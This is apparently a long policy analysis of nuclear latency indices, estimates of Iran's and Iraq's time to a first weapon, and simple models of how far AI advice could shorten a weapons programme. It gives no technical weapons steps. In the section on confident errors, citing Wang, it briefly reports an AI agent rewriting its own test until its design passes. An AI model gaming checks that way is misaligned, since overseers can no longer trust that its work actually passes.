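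The weights matter because one activity can be much stronger evidence of proficiency than another, yet an additive index would give one point for each. Suppose 95 percent of proficient states carry out one activity and only 5 percent of other states do. Seeing a state do it multiplies the odds that the state is proficient by 19. If the figures for another activity are 60 and 40 percent, seeing it multiplies the odds by only 1.5.

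The result is an estimate of each state's proficiency and a measure of its uncertainty. Smith and Spaniel report that their estimates fit known patterns of proficiency and show finer differences than earlier measures. According to Martinec's *Almost Nuclear*, slides on the two newer datasets, Smith and Spaniel found that weapons exploration, reprocessing and power plants were relatively noisy indicators. The finding on reprocessing is surprising because facility-based measures give it so much weight. One possible reason is that a small laboratory and an industrial plant can both count as reprocessing.

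Martinec also points out that the model does not explicitly allow for change over time or for links between activities. Such links are common in nuclear work. For instance, a reprocessing plant needs spent fuel from a reactor, so a state's reactor and its reprocessing plant are not independent pieces of evidence.

### Resources are not time

Before the two newer datasets appeared, Sagan objected that the political science indices measured resources, which bear on self-sufficiency, rather than the time a state would need to build a weapon. Japan's score of seven out of seven, for example, is compatible with two very different estimates. Outside observers often say Japan would need six months to a year. After North Korea's 2006 test, an internal Japanese government study reportedly estimated three to five years, because it included a new reactor, a larger reprocessing plant and a prototype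 warhead small enough for a missile.

One reply is that Jo and Gartzke were trying to explain which states start weapons programmes, and an index can help with that without predicting how long the programmes will take. They did find that states with more latent capability were more likely to start one. Part of Sagan's complaint is about their conclusion from this that the spread of technology outweighs the restraining effect of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Jo and Gartzke had no direct measure of how nuclear knowledge spreads, so they used the logarithm of the number of years since 1938. That figure is the same for every country in a given year and rises whether or not anyone learns anything.

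Fuhrmann and Tkach largely accepted the criticism and followed Sagan's advice to look at plants. Their measure still has no unit of time, but it does give some information about time, because a state with a working plant has already completed a step that takes many years. Sagan cites a 2005 study of past attempts, including failed ones, by the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory. In that study, centrifuge enrichment took an average of 14 years to reach significant production, and reprocessing took ten.

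Sagan doubts that such averages apply to new programmes, since suppliers, export controls and the states themselves have changed. Even so, Fuhrmann and Tkach's measure separates states that already have a plant from states that would have to build one, and this distinction probably explains more of the difference in how long states would need than anything else the indices cover. The measure cannot rank states that already have plants by how quickly they could finish a weapon, because it does not cover weaponization. Smith and Spaniel's method deals with weighting and measurement error, which are separate problems, and its proficiency estimates do not convert into months.

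### Where AI could enter the indices

The researchers built these indices before capable AI existed, so applying them to AI is analysis rather than one of their findings. It helps to separate the components that AI advice might replace from those it cannot. In Jo and Gartzke's index, uranium, nitric acid capacity and electricity are physical. The other four components stand for specialists, but Jo and Gartzke infer these from physical evidence too. A state that gained an excellent AI adviser would therefore keep the same score until it produced steel or ran a reactor for three years.

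Suppose, as an extreme case, that AI could fully replace all four kinds of specialist, so that every country received those four points. Japan and Peru would stay at seven. South Africa, Trinidad and Tobago, and North Korea would all move to six from their 2001 scores. A country with no uranium, no industry and no electricity would go from zero to four, which was North Korea's score when it already had separated plutonium. An additive index would greatly exaggerate what expertise alone can do, because it allows expertise to make up for missing material.

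A facility-based measure would not change at first. AI could affect it only by helping a state build a plant sooner, or build one it could not otherwise have built. Allison and Herzog expect some help of this kind, but in their model of AI and proliferation they assume that even with "superintelligent design aids", a state would still be limited by the material available and by how fast plants can process it. They did not estimate this limit from past programmes, but it fits the long building times in the historical record.

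AI could raise a state's nuclear proficiency without visibly changing its activities, in which case Smith and Spaniel's model would underestimate that proficiency. AI could also make some activities easier. The model's difficulty estimates come from states that worked without AI, so it would overestimate the overall proficiency of a state that managed one of these activities with AI's help. To correct this, researchers would have to re-estimate the difficulties, which would require years of new observations.

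If AI supplied only expertise, Peru would still have to build a plant to make fissile material. Japan already has the material, but it also has plenty of engineers and physicists, so an AI adviser that replaced ordinary specialists would add little. AI would shorten the path most for a state that had fissile material but too few people who knew how to use it. None of the indices reliably identifies such states, because they infer skill from reactors and the production of cars and acids, and North Korea shows that this inference can be badly wrong.

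## Time to a weapon once fissile material is in hand

AI advice could probably save the most time for a state that already has its fissile material, but it cannot save more than the time the state still needs to make a weapon. Published figures for that time range from about a week to two years. Much of this range comes from officials and analysts using different start and end points, often without saying so.

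### The IAEA's planning figures

The shortest times come from the IAEA, which uses them to decide how often its inspectors should check a state's material. Its 2022 safeguards glossary defines a "significant quantity" as the approximate amount for which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded". The amount is 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, or 8 kilograms of plutonium. Both amounts include an allowance for manufacturing losses, so they are units for counting material and do not show how much a particular design would need.

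The agency then estimates a "conversion time", the time a state would need to turn its material into the finished metal parts of a device. This is seven to ten days if the material is already metal, and one to three weeks for most other separated plutonium and highly enriched uranium. Conversion would take one to three months for material still inside used reactor fuel, and three to twelve months for uranium enriched to less than 20 percent.

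The IAEA bases its timeliness goals on these conversion times because inspectors have to notice missing material before a state could finish converting it. The goals in an earlier edition of the glossary, IAEA (2001), are one month for separated material that a state could use directly in a weapon, three months for such material still in used fuel, and one year for material that would first need enrichment or time in a reactor.

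These figures do not forecast how long a state would take to build its first weapon, because the agency treats most of weaponization as already done. It assumes that the state has every facility it needs, has rehearsed the processes with substitute materials, and has made, assembled and tested all the device's non-nuclear parts. It also leaves out the time needed to move the material and assemble the finished device. These assumptions are sensible for an inspectorate, which would rather raise an alarm too early than too late.

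Iran's case shows how much the IAEA's planning figures leave out. By 2025, Iran had a large stock of uranium enriched to 60 percent, which by those figures it could turn into finished metal parts in one to three weeks. American officials thought in 2022 that Iran would need about a year for weaponization. The two figures are compatible because most of that year would be spent on work that the IAEA assumes a state has already done.

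### The one-year standard and its collapse

Iran has been the subject of more published estimates than any other state without nuclear weapons. The US Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026) traces the American estimates to the 2015 nuclear deal, in which Iran accepted limits on its enrichment plants and uranium stock in return for sanctions relief. The negotiators chose these limits to keep Iran's breakout time at a year or more for at least ten years.

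| Date | Who gave the estimate | Estimate | Clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | US government | At least one year | Breakout time |
| 2015 | US intelligence agencies | One year | Weaponization, alongside material production |
| March 2022 | State Department official | As little as one week | Breakout time |
| April 2022 | State Department official | About one year | Weaponization |
| March 2023 | General Mark Milley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | "Several months" | "An actual nuclear weapon", assumptions not explained |
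| May 2025 | Defense Intelligence Agency | "Probably less than one week" | Breakout time |

Breakout time, the figure officials quoted most often, fell from a year to a week because the United States left the deal in 2018 and Iran began to exceed the deal's limits in 2019. By the government's own figures, the total time to a weapon changed little, staying at about a year. In 2015 the agencies assumed that Iran could produce the fissile material and do the weapons work at the same time, with each taking about a year. By 2022 they estimated that producing the material would take only a week, but the weapons work would still take about a year.

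Officials quoted breakout time because negotiators could turn it into limits on plants and stocks. A State Department official told the Congressional Research Service in 2021 that it was "a useful metric to help quantify" American aims in the talks with Iran. The calculation assumed that Iran would use its declared plants, but American agencies thought it more likely to use a secret one.

State Department officials said that Iran's breakout time would stay below the one-year standard even if Iran returned to all the limits in the deal, because it had learned to run more advanced centrifuges and would retain that knowledge.

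The April 2022 estimate is the most informative of the weaponization figures because the official explained part of its basis. It accounted for "assessed knowledge gaps" and described Iran's "fastest reasonable path" to closing them. The year is therefore a judgement about how quickly a competent effort could finish, and mismanagement or sabotage would add delays. The official did not say how much of the year Iran would spend closing the gaps, which would be the most useful thing to know for judging AI uplift.

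General Milley's estimate of "several months", given to Congress eleven months later, is hard to compare with the earlier estimate because he may have had a simpler device in mind, or thought that Iran had made progress. American intelligence agencies believe that Iran stopped an organised weapons programme in late 2003. For years they added that Iran was not doing the key work needed for a device it could test. They repeated that statement in their annual threat assessment for 2024, but omitted it from their later reports on Iran in 2024 and 2025. The Congressional Research Service notes that Iran may have resumed some of the work.

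*US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran's nuclear program, sources say*, a Reuters story carried by the Miami Herald in May 2026, reported a shorter estimate. Two unnamed sources told Reuters that American agencies had concluded before June 2025 that Iran could probably enrich the uranium and build a bomb in around three to six months. Enrichment would have taken about a week, so nearly all of that time was for weaponization. This is a quarter to a half of the 2022 estimate, and the sources did not say whether Iran had advanced or the agencies had begun to assume a cruder bomb.

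### What the United States and Israel disagreed about in June 2025

In June 2025 Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites, and the United States joined nine days later. Leaders and agencies disagreed widely about how close Iran was to a weapon. Tulsi Gabbard, the US Director of National Intelligence, had testified in March that Iran was not building one, although its stock of enriched uranium was unprecedented (Sherman 2025, PolitiFact). President Trump said Iran was "a few weeks" from a weapon (*Trump and US Intelligence Appear at Odds Over Iran's Nuclear Progress*, Reader Supported News). The Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, described a secret plan that would give Iran a test device, and possibly a first usable one, "within months and certainly less than a year".

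Netanyahu's figure is close to the American agencies' estimates. Their three to six months fits his "within months", and their older estimate of a year is only just over his limit. Trump's figure of a few weeks matches only the time needed to make the fissile material. The independent experts Sherman cites estimated months to two years, but for a bomb ready to launch, which takes longer to build than a test device.

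The American and Israeli governments disagreed mainly about whether Iran had begun moving toward a weapon. The American agencies held that Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, had not restarted the weapons programme he suspended in 2003. According to Just Security's *Why War, Why Now*, the dispute centred on how much it mattered that Khamenei had not ordered a weapon if Iran could build one quickly once he did, and on Israel's conclusion that Iran intended to rush to build one as its regional allies collapsed. John Ratcliffe, the CIA director, took a position near Israel's. He told senators in a closed hearing that Iran had enriched so much uranium to 60 percent, and so fast, that the lack of an order was a limited guide.

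The two sides drew different conclusions from much the same evidence. *Disruption or Dismantlement*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes shared intelligence that pointed to possible weapons work, including experiments with explosives and meetings of nuclear scientists. It attributes the disagreement to differences in doctrine, assumptions and tolerance for risk. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, later said that in June 2025 his agency had no information pointing to a systematic Iranian programme to build a weapon.

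If Iran's scientists had finished some of the work in 2024, they would have needed less time to build a bomb in June 2025, whether or not Khamenei had approved one. An outsider who is unsure about the research will be just as unsure how long a bomb would have taken.

### Estimates since the strikes

Most of the new estimates that followed the strikes were of how far Iran had been set back. A setback is the time Iran needs after the attack minus the time it needed before, which is like uplift with the sign reversed. Price, Jalonick and colleagues (2025), in *Defense Department intelligence report suggests U.S. strikes ...*, reported for the Associated Press that an early Defense Intelligence Agency assessment put the setback at a few months. Trump rejected the assessment and insisted that the strikes had "obliterated" the programme.

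The Arms Control Association's *Israel and U.S. Strike Iran's Nuclear Program* collects official estimates made after the June 2025 strikes. On 25 June, Israel's Atomic Energy Commission said the attacks had set back Iran's ability to build nuclear weapons "by many years". Tulsi Gabbard, the US Director of National Intelligence, said Iran would need "years" to rebuild its three main nuclear sites. On 2 July, the Pentagon estimated the setback at one to two years. Rafael Grossi, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, thought Iran could be enriching uranium again in a "matter of months".

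Gabbard and Grossi could both be right, because rebuilding three large sites takes much longer than starting a small enrichment plant. In the Carnegie Endowment podcast *Iran Will Probably Still Get Nukes* (Bateman and Acton, 2026), the physicist James Acton says Iran had built enough centrifuges to look like a supplier of reactor fuel, and supplying reactors takes far more enrichment capacity than making a bomb. Iran would need many years to restore a programme of that size, he says, but it does not need one that big to make a weapon.

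The American agencies' later estimate covered the time needed for both the fissile material and the weapon. According to the three sources in the Miami Herald, the agencies put this at three to six months before the strikes and about nine months to a year afterwards. The implied setback is around six months, though comparing opposite ends of the two ranges gives anything from three to nine. That is much closer to the first leaked assessment than to "many years".

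The second war, which the United States and Israel began on 28 February 2026, did not change the agencies' estimate. In early May, after two months of war and a truce, they still thought Iran would need up to a year. American forces had concentrated on conventional military targets, and Iran appeared to have kept its uranium, including about 440 kilograms enriched to 60 percent. The IAEA considers Iran's highly enriched uranium enough for ten bombs if Iran enriches it further. That figure is based on the IAEA's counting unit, the significant quantity. The 440 kilograms contain about 264 kilograms of uranium-235, or between ten and eleven significant quantities. The IAEA has been unable to verify where this material is.

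The estimate of nine months to a year therefore covers more than weaponization. Iran would also have to recover its uranium and set up somewhere to enrich it, and American and Iranian officials have said it was not enriching any in 2026. Iran might do its weapons work during that delay, or it might wait until it had the material. The sources did not say which the agencies assumed.

Israel's killing of Iranian nuclear scientists makes the estimate even less certain. David Albright, a former nuclear inspector, told Reuters that "know-how certainly can be destroyed" and that the deaths had made it much less certain that Iran could build a bomb that worked as intended. Acton, however, argues that many scientists survived, along with the underground sites and almost certainly a large stock of centrifuge parts. Neither estimates the delay in months.

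Several later estimates measure something other than weaponization time. Acton gave even odds in June 2026 that Iran would have a nuclear weapon within three years. That forecast includes the chance that Iran's leaders never order a bomb, order one late, or are stopped, so it is consistent with a technical path of a year or less. Richard Nephew, a researcher at Columbia University, estimated Iran's capability in *Enriched uranium stockpile undercuts Trump claim of Iran's 'essential denuclearization'* (Jacobson 2026). He thought Iran could probably build a weapon "in a couple of years" even from scratch, given what it has learned. Starting from scratch would include making new material, so his figure is better read as a limit on the whole path than as a weaponization time.

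Another estimate measures the time to a missile warhead. According to Ynet's *Iran's Mojtaba Khamenei pursuing nuclear warhead, US intelligence says* (2026), American agencies assessed in July that Iran's new supreme leader wanted a weapon that a long-range missile could carry. A New York Times headline from the same day, which Jacobson lists, more mildly called him "more open" to pursuing a weapon. If Ynet's stronger version is correct, the estimates for a first device understate how long it would take to get the weapon he wants.

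Politicians still quote much shorter times. Vesti.az's *Президент США* (2026), a Russian-language news report from October, quotes Trump telling supporters in Texas that Iran had been three or four weeks from a nuclear weapon in February, "maybe less". Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, had already called such claims a lie. These claims conflict with the American agencies' estimate of nine months to a year, and the Arms Control Association found that neither Trump nor Netanyahu had presented evidence that a weapons effort was under way when the attack began. In October 2026 the Congressional Research Service described the current weaponization timeline as "unclear".

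### Iraq's deadline of April 1991

Iraq once tried to build a nuclear weapon by a deadline, which Iran has never done as far as anyone outside the country knows. After Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990 and an American-led coalition began to gather against it, it started a crash effort to build a weapon from the highly enriched uranium it already had in its research reactor fuel. That fuel was under IAEA safeguards, so using it would have broken Iraq's treaty commitments. *Iraq's Rush to Get Nuclear Bomb for Gulf War Disclosed* (Los Angeles Times, 1995) reported that the target was a usable weapon by April 1991, about eight months after the invasion.

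The coalition began bombing in January 1991, about three months before the target date, and the effort ended without a weapon. Iraq had made little progress with the material. According to the Washington Institute's *Iraq's Nuclear Weapons Program*, the highly enriched uranium that left the country after the war was in the form of reactor fuel. Iraq also could not rely on its own enrichment, which the Federation of American Scientists describes as still far from production that January.

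Later judgements suggest that the deadline was too tight, though not by many years. The Middle East Policy Council's *How Saddam Almost Built His Bomb* concludes that Iraq might well have succeeded in a year. It also quotes an American intelligence estimate from the time that Iraq would need six months to a year to build a device once it had highly enriched uranium. If the uranium had been ready in August 1990, Iraq would have finished between February and August 1991, but it still had to extract the uranium from the fuel. The Washington Institute says only that Iraq would have finished no sooner than 1991.

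The crash effort of August 1990 also sped up a weapons programme that had been running for years, so even a year from the order to the device would have been the last stage of a longer project. The reactor fuel held enough material for only one bomb, or perhaps two.

Before the war, many outsiders had expected Iraq to take much longer. The Federation of American Scientists records a view from around 1990 that Iraq was unlikely to succeed before 1995 without significant foreign support. That was a reasonable estimate for Iraq's own enrichment programme, which the Washington Institute also thinks would have produced a small arsenal by the mid-1990s. It was much too long for a bomb made from fuel that Iraq already owned. Using that fuel, the same scientists were about a year from a bomb, compared with about five years through enrichment.

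### A device, a missile warhead and an arsenal

A crash effort would probably produce a crude device first, and the estimates for Iraq and Iran show that the later stages would add time. According to the American estimate, Iraq's device would have had many problems and been too big for a missile. Iraq was separately developing a modified missile, and the Federation of American Scientists reports an estimate that this work needed another six months. That estimate covers only the missile, and Iraq would also have had to develop a smaller device.

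| Finish | Time from having the material | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Crude device | About three months to two years | Estimates for Iran and Iraq, and past programmes |
| Weapon that a missile can carry | About one to three years | Up to two years for Iran, according to the experts in Sherman; longer for a state with less missile experience |
| Tested arsenal | Three years or more | Past programmes |

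Only the first row is based on several separate estimates. The upper end of the second row is a judgement, because it adds a year to the longest figure Sherman reports. The third row is based on states such as North Korea and India, which needed years more after a first test.

### A defensible range

A state with a working industrial base, enough fissile material and some earlier weapons research would probably need six months to two years to build a first crude device, with about a year as the central estimate. The American estimate for Iran in 2022, the later judgement on Iraq and the 1977 study by Wohlstetter's team all give about a year. India took two years from its 1972 authorisation, which is at the upper end of the range.

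Three months is possible only for a state that has already done most of the weapons work. The American agencies' lowest estimate for Iran before June 2025 fits this case, because Iran had run an organised programme until 2003 and had kept many of its scientists. A state that had prepared everything could be faster still and come close to the IAEA's conversion times. A badly run programme could take much longer than two years, as the failures since 1970 suggest.

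The time a state needs to build a weapon once it has fissile material depends most on how much weapons research it has already done, which is also the factor outsiders know least about. In most past programmes this interval was short because such research had begun before the material was ready. A latent state that had avoided weapons research would not have that head start.

Estimates also vary with the definition of success. A leader who would accept an untested device with a fair chance of failing can have one sooner than a leader who wants confidence that it will work, and published estimates seldom specify which case they mean. The fastest estimates are for an effort with steady funding and no interruptions, whereas Iran would now be working under foreign surveillance and the threat of another attack, with some of its senior scientists dead.

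The estimates for Iraq and Iran have never been tested against an outcome. War stopped Iraq's programme, and Iran has not built a bomb, so both figures are expert judgements about unfinished work. Both are about a year, which is somewhat reassuring, but the analysts drew on the same few past programmes and may share the same mistakes.

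## How a faster task changes the length of the whole programme

If AI makes one kind of work four times faster, a weapons programme shortens by less than a factor of four, because other work may make up most of the programme and may already set its pace. Dividing the programme into three broad classes of work is enough to work out the saving, without any detail about weapons. The classes are analysis and design, making and testing things, and organisation and supply, which includes hiring, buying and management.

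### The formula and its limit

Let T be the programme's length without AI, f the share of that time that goes on work AI can speed up, and s the factor by which AI speeds it up. The work that AI does not touch still takes (1 − f)T. The rest used to take fT and now takes fT/s. The new length is the sum of the two:

T′ = T[(1 − f) + f/s]

Subtracting this from T gives the uplift in months:

T − T′ = Tf(1 − 1/s)

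Suppose, with invented numbers, that a programme would take 24 months without AI, and that AI makes the tasks filling 30 percent of that time four times faster. Those tasks shrink from 7.2 months to 1.8, while the rest of the work still takes 16.8. The programme now takes 18.6 months, a saving of 5.4. Even if AI made those tasks instantaneous, the programme would still take 16.8 months.

The table gives the length of the same invented programme, in months, for other values of f and s.

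| Share of time AI touches | Twice as fast | Four times as fast | Infinitely fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 22.8 | 22.2 | 21.6 |
| 30 percent | 20.4 | 18.6 | 16.8 |
| 50 percent | 18.0 | 15.0 | 12.0 |
| 70 percent | 15.6 | 11.4 | 7.2 |

In the worked example, making AI infinitely fast would save another 1.8 months, while applying it to 50 percent of the programme's time instead of 30 percent would save another 3.6. A model's speed alone is therefore not enough to work out how many months it would save. The saving also scales with T. The same AI would take about six weeks off a six-month programme and more than five months off a two-year one. Published estimates of weaponization time range from roughly six months to two years.

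Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who presented the argument in 1967. Wang (2026), in *Between Spark and Silicon*, applies it to chip design. If writing a design takes a fifth of a project and AI does it 20 times faster, the whole project goes only 1.235 times faster. Even if writing the design took no time, the project would go only 1.25 times faster. Wang adds that we therefore shouldn't extrapolate from one fast stage, but that the gains could be large if AI speeds up the other stages as well.

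The formula can give each class of work its own speed-up. Suppose a 24-month programme consists of 7.2 months of analysis, 12 of making and testing, and 4.8 of organisation and supply. If AI makes the analysis four times faster, the making and testing 1.2 times faster, and the organisation and supply 1.5 times faster, the programme takes 1.8 + 10 + 3.2 = 15 months. The fourfold speed-up saves 5.4 months, and the two smaller ones still save 3.6 months together because they apply to 16.8 of the original 24 months.

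The closest published calculation concerns medical research. In *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?*, Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues (2025) considered a hypothetical three-year project with 24 months of mental work and 12 of laboratory work. Three of the laboratory months could not be shortened, because cells and animals need time to grow. Doubling the speed of everything else, which they thought realistic for the AI of 2025, cut the project to 19.5 months. Making only the mental work faster, by a factor of 100, cut it to 12.2 months. When they also made the other nine laboratory months 25 times faster, the project took 3.6 months, three of which were spent waiting for cells and animals to grow.

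Seven of the eight senior researchers they consulted thought the 25-fold speed-up for running experiments was too high, and all seven who answered on designing experiments thought 100-fold was too high. All eight expected the scientific community's ability to absorb new tools to be at least a moderate limit. A weapons programme probably involves proportionally more physical work than this imaginary project, which would lower the maximum time AI could save, but the proportions for any given state are not public.

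### Where the formula is too strict

Amdahl's law treats the amount of other work as fixed, but better analysis can reduce it. In the invented example, suppose that better designs also let the team skip a quarter of its 12 months of making and testing. The programme then takes 15.6 months instead of 18.6, which is less than the supposed minimum of 16.8. That minimum was too high because f counted only the 30 percent of the programme that AI worked on directly, and AI also shortened the making and testing.

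A reply in the online discussion *Couldn’t the Amdahl’s Law argument work in the opposite direction* makes the same concession about AI research. Choosing experiments extremely well can partly make up for running them slowly, but the slowest step can still hold up a complex process.

In Jones (2025), *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, the gain from better machines depends heavily on this kind of compensation. Jones models a laboratory that has a fixed budget and spends a third of it on machines, including AI. If no kind of work can make up for a shortage of another, the model's equations imply that infinitely capable machines would make progress 1.5 times as fast, the same limit that Amdahl's law gives. If plenty of one kind can partly make up for too little of another, the limit in Jones's main example rises to 2.25 times. If machines also take over a quarter of the work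 that people do now, it rises to 4 times, and if they take over nine tenths, to 225 times.

These figures measure progress per dollar, so they do not convert directly into months. Jones expects the largest gains in fields such as pure mathematics, where nearly all of the work is thinking, and modest gains in fields where experiments are a large part of the work. A weapons programme is closer to the experimental fields, because it involves building things and testing whether they work.

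Running many copies of a model is another possible way round the limit. *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, from the research group Epoch AI, argues that extra researchers, human or artificial, help only as far as they can divide the work into different useful tasks and combine the results. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) draws the same conclusion for AI agents on unfamiliar work, where progress waits for a person to think something through. It also cites Gustafson's law, which describes using extra capacity to do more in the same time. A state could use AI in this way to make a first weapon more reliable, or to make several. This would have military value, but the uplift in months would be zero because the date of the first device would not change.

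### Work that runs in parallel

The formula adds up the stages as if a team did one thing at a time. In real programmes, many tasks run at once, and the earliest possible finish is set by the critical path, the longest chain of tasks in which each has to wait for the one before. *On the Complexity of Delaying an Adversary's Project* (Brown, Carlyle and colleagues, 2005) sets out the mathematics, giving each task a normal duration and a minimum one that no extra money or staff can reduce.

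Suppose analysis takes six months, fitting out a workshop takes ten, and the two run side by side. Making and testing can start only when both are finished and takes another eight months, so the project takes 18 months. If AI cuts the analysis to one month, the project still takes 18, because the team has to wait for the workshop. Wang describes the same effect in chip design, where a faster design tool saves no time if the design would have been ready before a compulsory review anyway.

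In the formula, f therefore has to be the share of time on the critical path. In this example, analysis makes up a quarter of the total months of work but none of the critical path, so an assessor who set f to a quarter would predict a saving that would not occur.

The critical path can also move. If the state fits out its workshop in three months instead of ten, analysis becomes the longer task and the project takes 14 months. AI that cuts the analysis to one month now saves three months, because the team still has to wait for the workshop. The same AI would have saved no time when the workshop took ten months.

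Fissile material is the most important case. If a state needs 60 months to make its material and 24 months for weaponization, and does both at once, the whole programme takes 60 months. It would still take 60 months if AI cut weaponization to 18.6 months, or even to one. If the state waited for the material before starting on the weapon, the programme would take 84 months, and the cut to 18.6 would shorten it to 78.6. Most real programmes fall between these extremes, because the last part of weaponization needs the material itself.

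When task durations are uncertain, speeding up a task that is usually expected to finish before the critical path does can still shorten the programme slightly. *Interdiction Games on Markovian PERT Networks* treats the duration of each task in a weapons project as random and judges the project by its expected length. Suppose the workshop always takes ten months and the analysis takes either four or twelve, with equal chances. The analysis averages only eight months, but half the time it finishes last, so the average wait for both is eleven months. AI that makes the analysis four times faster would cut that to ten, because the analysis would always finish before the workshop.

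### A published project network

In *Anatomy of a Project to Produce a First Nuclear Weapon* (2006), Harney, Brown and colleagues at the US Naval Postgraduate School applied this method to a hypothetical programme to produce a first small batch of nuclear weapons. They mapped the programme's tasks and the links between them, then estimated the time, labour, energy and money each task would take, both at normal speed and when the state hurried. They used project-management software to calculate the earliest possible completion date for two levels of resources, and repeated the calculation for a state that could skip some steps, for instance because it had acquired its material ready-made.

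Harney explained in a 2007 Stanford talk, *Anatomy of a Project to Produce Nuclear Weapons*, that the network was meant to help governments compare ways of stopping a programme. Brown, Carlyle and colleagues (2009) used it in *Interdicting a Nuclear-Weapons Project* to search for the set of interferences that would delay completion the most. Their imaginary state sees each interference and rearranges its work to lose as little time as possible.

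AI uplift is the same problem in reverse, since it shortens tasks instead of lengthening them, and rearrangement matters here too. Giving analysts a better tool might not save the state any time by itself, but the state could save more time than the formula predicts if it moved the people it no longer needed for analysis to a slower task.

This kind of network is better suited to finding which tasks matter than to predicting a date. Harney and colleagues calculated the earliest possible completion, which assumes that the state manages its project about as well as anyone could. According to Hymans, most programmes begun since 1970 were managed far less well. An estimate of the time AI would save, if calculated from such a network, would be the difference between two best-case schedules, and it could be quite wrong for a programme that spends much of its time on confusion and rework.

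*Nuclear Weapons Latency* addresses part of this problem by simulation. The thesis assumes that the state has decided to build a weapon, and that the analyst knows the network of possible routes and can estimate how long each activity takes. It then simulates the project many times with varying durations, which gives a spread of completion times as well as an average. As a check, the thesis also simulates the American, Pakistani and South African programmes. One result is that A. Q. Khan, who brought stolen centrifuge designs to Pakistan, changed the country's route to a weapon but may have done little to shorten the time. Even valuable help can save little time if the state had another route that would have taken about as long.

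### Failed attempts

So far each task has succeeded the first time. In practice, a team designs something, makes it, tests it, and often has to start again. Let L be the length of one such cycle and p the chance that it succeeds. The team always spends L on the first cycle, and with probability 1 − p it is then back where it began. The expected time E therefore satisfies E = L + (1 − p)E, which gives:

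E = L/p

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each cycle takes four months and has a one in three chance of success. The expected time to success is 12 months. If AI raises the chance to one in two, the expected time falls to eight months, even though each cycle still takes four. To save as much time through speed alone, AI would have to shorten every cycle by a third, including the time spent on making and testing.

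A higher chance of success in each cycle also makes long delays rarer. If the chance is one in three, the team has about a 9 percent chance of failing in all of the first six cycles, which take two years. If it is one in two, the chance of six failures is under 2 percent. AI may therefore save more time by preventing mistakes than by speeding up work, particularly where each test depends on slow physical preparation.

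AI's advice about mistakes saves less time if the team also learns from its own failures. Suppose the chance of success without AI rises from a third on the first attempt to two thirds on the second, and the third attempt always works. The expected time without AI is then about seven and a half months instead of 12. If AI raises the first two chances to a half and three quarters, it saves only about one month, because the team would soon have found its mistakes without help.

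Old forecasts for Iran give a rough idea of how long analysts expected setbacks to delay a programme. The best estimates in 2006 were that Iran was five to ten years from being able to enrich enough uranium for a weapon (Carnegie Endowment, 2006). A worst-case estimate had Iran with a bomb by the end of 2009, under four years away, but only if it avoided the technical problems that such programmes usually have. Those problems were mostly in making the material. North Korea is the clearest public example of a setback with the device itself. Its first test largely failed, and the second came more than two and a half years later, though politics as well as engineering determined that interval.

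### Confident errors

AI can also lower the chance that a cycle succeeds, by giving a team wrong answers that look right. If that chance falls from a third to a quarter, the expected time rises from 12 months to 16. If the same AI also shortens each cycle from four months to three, the expected time is 12 months, the same as without AI. In general, AI saves time only if it shortens the cycle by a larger proportion than it reduces the chance of success.

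The later an error is found, the more time it wastes. A mistake noticed the same afternoon wastes only an afternoon's work, while one discovered in a failed test may waste the whole cycle. Wang notes that a second AI system may also miss the mistake, because two models can share training data or start from the same mistaken assumption. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between two independent checks. Wang's most serious case is an AI agent that rewrites its own test until its design passes.

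More output can also slow a programme down. Suppose AI produces ten plausible designs a month and the workshop can make and test two. Unless someone can pick out the good ones with little effort, the rest wait in a queue or take up the time of the experts who have to read them. Wang argues that this can reduce the number of designs accepted even as more are proposed.

This objection will probably weaken as models improve and make fewer errors, but it will matter longest in work that is hard to check. Software either runs or fails within seconds, and the model can try again at once. When the only decisive check is a slow physical test, the state needs experienced people who can recognise a bad answer before the test, and a secret programme has fewer of them to ask.

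### States with and without material

Which of these effects matters most depends on the state's starting position. The examples below use invented figures and differ only in whether the state has fissile material and how strong its scientific base is. They assume that a state without fissile material works on weaponization while producing it. They also assume that AI speeds up 30 percent of weaponization time, making that part 1.5 times faster for a state with many experts of its own and four times faster for a state with few.

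| Starting position | Months without AI | AI speeds up weaponization only | AI also takes 10 percent off making material |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material, strong science | 12 | 10.8 | 10.8 |
| Material, weak science | 36 | 27.9 | 27.9 |
| No material, strong science | 60 | 60 | 54 |
| No material, weak science | 96 | 96 | 86.4 |

Among states that already have material, the one with weak science saves far more time, 8.1 months against 1.2. Its programme is longer to begin with, and AI adds more to what its own people can do. It may also have more failures to avoid. But it is less able to notice when AI is wrong, and its programme may take 36 months for reasons that advice cannot fix. If bad management causes so much of the delay that AI affects only a tenth of the programme's time, the saving falls to 2.7 months.

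States that lack fissile material gain nothing in the third column, because weaponization is not on their critical path. In the last column, taking a tenth off a five-year effort to make material saves six months, five times the saving for the strong state that already has material. The case for concentrating on states that already have material therefore depends on AI doing little to speed up its production. Allison and Herzog would dispute that AI would do so little, and the long construction times in past programmes don't rule out a saving of a tenth.

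A state can also change its starting position without AI. *Nuclear Weapons Latency* simulated South Korea's options and found that developing either enrichment or reprocessing would shorten its path, and that commercial enrichment would shorten it most. Once a commercial enrichment plant had produced enough material, weaponization would move on to the critical path, and AI help with weaponization, which had previously saved no time, would begin to shorten the programme.

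### What an assessor would need to know

To turn evidence about AI into a number of months for a real state, an assessor would need most of the following.

| Quantity | What is public |
|---|---|
| Time without AI, on a stated clock | A broad range, roughly six months to two years from material to a first device |
| Material the state already has | Often known where safeguards apply; unverified in Iran since the 2025 strikes |
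| Weapons research already done | Mostly secret |
| Which tasks run in parallel | Modelled for hypothetical programmes, unknown for current ones |
| Share of the critical path that AI can touch | Unknown |
| Speed-up in each class of work | Measured in other fields, with little direct evidence for weapons work |
| Length of a cycle and its chance of success, with and without AI | Unknown |

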